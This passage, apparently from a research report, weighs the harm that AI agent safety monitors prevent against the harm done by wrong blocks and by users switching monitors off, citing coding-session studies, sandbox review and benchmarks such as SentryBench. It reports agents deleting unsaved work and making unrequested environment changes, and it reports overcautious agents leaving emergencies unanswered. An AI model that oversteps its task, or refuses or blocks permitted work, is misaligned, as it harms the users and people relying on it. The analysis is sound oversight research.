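| 0.01% | 0.11% | 2.1% | 1 in 7,800 |

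At a base rate of 1%, the two-stage monitor would do more good than harm even if every wrong block led to an equally harmful substitute. At a base rate of 0.01%, it would do more harm than good if about one wrong block in 50 led to such a substitute.

Severity matters just as much. If the average harmful action is ten times as bad as the average harmful substitute, every break-even value rises tenfold. At a base rate of 0.1%, the stricter setting would then do more harm than it prevents only if more than 1 in 78 extra wrong blocks led to a harmful substitute. A tenfold difference is plausible where the monitor guards against leaked credentials or deleted production data, because an agent with a harmless goal will usually do less damage than that when it takes another route. Blocking when in doubt therefore makes most sense when an agent is probably under attack, when a mistake would be disastrous,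 or both.

Developers can also raise the share of checked actions that are unsafe by not checking safe ones. OpenAI's Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and a second agent reviewed the other 720.

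If all the harmful actions were among those 720, an overall base rate of 0.1% would become 1.4% among reviewed actions. With Anthropic's error rates, the break-even for the stricter setting would rise from 1 in 780 to about 1 in 55. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because actions that leave the sandbox look riskier and may trigger more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that an agent may do harm inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

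### Estimates of the base rate

The best evidence on real damage comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues' *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). They used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for cases where a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. The model found 16,118 such cases, of which 1,361 involved damage that was easy to reverse and 11 involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one of the 11, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer hadn't saved to it.

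These counts are per session, but the balance depends on a rate per action. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. If that average held for all 20,574 sessions, they would contain about 1.2 million calls.

| What counts as harm | Cases | Approximate share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Any damage | 1,372 | 0.11% |
| Damage beyond the code or current task | 332 | 0.03% |
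| Damage that was hard to reverse | 11 | 0.001% |

The first row is close to the 0.1% assumed above, but most of its cases are broken builds and similar faults, which a safety monitor isn't meant to stop. The narrower definitions give much lower base rates. They also raise *H*, because the remaining cases are worse. Fewer substitute actions would be as harmful as those cases. A developer who counts only disasters among the harms prevented must also count only disasters among the harms added.

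All three shares are rough estimates. They leave out harmful actions that a person or safeguard stopped, and damage that developers repaired without comment, so the true base rate before monitoring is probably higher. Many of the sessions took place in code editors, where agents may make fewer calls than the 59 assumed. The model's severity grades matched the researchers' final judgement in only 64 of 100 test cases, so the count of 11 is especially uncertain.

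A broader definition of harm gives a far higher base rate. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their tasks, found that agents made unrequested changes to their environment, such as installing packages, in up to 53% of system tasks. If half of all 59-call sessions included one such change, the base rate would be near 1%. Most of these changes do little damage, so counting them raises *q* but lowers *H*.

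### If users switch the monitor off

A monitor can't catch harmful actions while it is off. Suppose its recall is *R* when it is on, and users switch it off for a share *u* of their agents' actions. If those actions are as likely to be harmful as the rest, its effective recall is *R* × (1 − *u*).

The first stage alone has a recall of 93%, compared with 83% for both stages together. If its extra wrong blocks led users to switch it off for 11% more of their work, its effective recall would also fall to 83%. It would then stop no more harm than the two-stage version, which makes about 400 wrong blocks, while still making about 7,500 itself. This would be true even if no wrong block led directly to harm.

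The loss could be greater than the formula implies. Long tasks have the most wrong blocks, so users may be most tempted to switch the monitor off for them. Long tasks also give an agent more chances to do damage.

Trębacz and colleagues list frustration with approval requests as a reason users give Codex full access. They also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command that begins with "python". Anthropic's users do much the same, but neither company reports how users' behaviour changes when a monitor becomes stricter, which a developer would need to know to compare two settings.

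### Inputs that nobody has measured

| Input | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| False positive rate (*F*) | 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff |
| Recall (*R*) | 52 real harmful actions, and larger sets of invented ones |
| Base rate (*q*) | Rough estimates from 0.001% to 1%, depending on the definition of harm |
| Harm that happens despite a correct block (*D*) | About 20% in the staged high-risk scenarios of Lian and colleagues |
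| Harmful substitutes after wrong blocks (*w*) | None |
| Dangerous partial states after wrong blocks (*s*) | None |
| Severity of each harm (*H*, H_w, H_s) | Ratings, but no common scale |

The comparison between settings is uncertain because the 10-point difference in recall comes from only about five real harmful actions that the first stage flagged and the second released. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 21 points, which would put the break-even between about 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 400. On a larger sample, Anthropic's 1,000 invented data leaks, the difference was 3.9 points, for a break-even of about 1 in 2,100, but real agents may not fail in the same way. The false positive rates are much more precise, although they may not apply to other companies' work.

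The closest figures for *w* come from the OpenAI snapshot, where the reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions. After those denials, the agent took what Trębacz and colleagues call a safer path in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. This is encouraging, but they don't say how many of the seven denials were wrong or how they judged the new paths safer.

At a base rate of 0.1%, a developer who watched 13 wrong blocks and saw no serious harm could be about 95% confident that *w* is below 21%, and so that the two-stage monitor is better than no monitor. To justify the stricter setting, the developer would need the same confidence that *w* is below 1 in 780, which would take about 2,300 wrong blocks with no serious harm.

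Severity is also hard to weigh. Anthropic rated harm in real sessions from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database and 10 means irreversible harm to the whole company. These ratings rank harms, but they don't show whether a 10 is twice or a thousand times as bad as a 7.

### Measuring net benefit

An experiment can avoid some of these gaps by running a system with and without its monitor and comparing the total harm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for doing this with machines that use AI to interpret images, such as self-driving cars:

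- **Safety gain** is the average safety of the system with its monitor minus its average safety without it.
- **Residual hazard** is how far the monitored system still falls short of one whose AI never makes mistakes.
- **Availability cost** is how much of its normal work the system loses because of the monitor.

Safety gain is the harm a monitor prevents minus the harm it adds, so it can be negative. Availability cost measures lost work separately, so a monitor can't look safe only because the system does nothing.

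Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. When they scored it on detecting the car's perception errors, it seemed to remove most of the hazard with an availability loss of only 6.5%. But it prevented half of the accidents and eliminated 80% of the car's driving time when they measured what happened on the road.

Their other simulated example is closer to a wrong block. A drone that has lost track of its position looks for a safe place to land, and a monitor rechecks each candidate. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, perhaps over a road. The monitor removed 81% of the hazard when scored on spotting unsafe places, but 34% when scored on where the drone came down. In some cases it made the landing less safe by rejecting a good place.

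Later work doesn't always count this kind of harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures but describes needless interventions as a loss of availability. For agents, Sun and colleagues combine the scores on harmless tasks and for avoiding harm into an average that is high only if both are high. Monitors that refuse everything therefore score low, but the average ignores the base rate, so it can't show which of two monitors would do less harm in ordinary use.

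Medical researchers use a measure that does take the base rate into account. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* defines the net benefit of a test as

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

where *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the lowest risk at which a patient would want treatment. At a threshold of 20%, for example, a missed cancer counts as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

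For a monitor, *t* is the blocking threshold calculated earlier. In the example with 100,000 actions, at a threshold of 1%, the net benefit is equivalent to 8 prevented harms for the first stage alone and 79 for both stages. At 0.1%, the first stage alone has a slightly higher net benefit, 85 compared with 83 for both stages.

This approach replaces measured harms with a judgement about acceptable risk. That is useful because, as *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes, researchers usually can't measure the gain from a correct decision or the loss from a false positive. But a developer who overlooks the harm that wrong blocks cause will set the threshold too low.

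### Two direct comparisons

*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) measured total harm for simulated agents that handle emergency reports by assigning a harm score to each missed emergency and each unwarranted action. It compared ordinary agents with agents told not to act when in doubt. It also tested a targeted gate, which sent important actions to a person only when the agent had read text matching a known attack pattern.

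| Model | Emergencies missed: ordinary | Emergencies missed: cautious | Harm: ordinary | Harm: cautious | Harm: targeted gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 65% | 0.85 | 1.33 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

Caution did the most harm with every model. Without it, attacks succeeded at most 3.7% of the time, so it had little to prevent. The added harm came from emergencies that nobody responded to. The balance above leaves out this kind of harm, which can occur without a harmful substitute or a partial state. Where inaction is dangerous, as in the warfarin trial, a developer should count this as part of the harm of each wrong block.

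The experiment tested cautious instructions rather than a monitor that blocks actions, and the size of the effect depends on the costs and mix of cases that Yusuf and colleagues chose. The 100% figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 come from only eight or nine emergencies each.

In *AgentGuard*, learned rules made 129 runs safer and 7 less safe, but every task contained a planted problem. Suppose the rules help only in tasks with a problem, do harm equally often in all tasks, and produce gains and losses that are equally serious. They would then lower safety overall if fewer than about one task in 18 contained a problem. Because this estimate relies on only 7 harmful cases, the true threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about one task in 9 to one in 45. The rules only advised the agent, so the threshold could be different for a monitor that enforces its rules.
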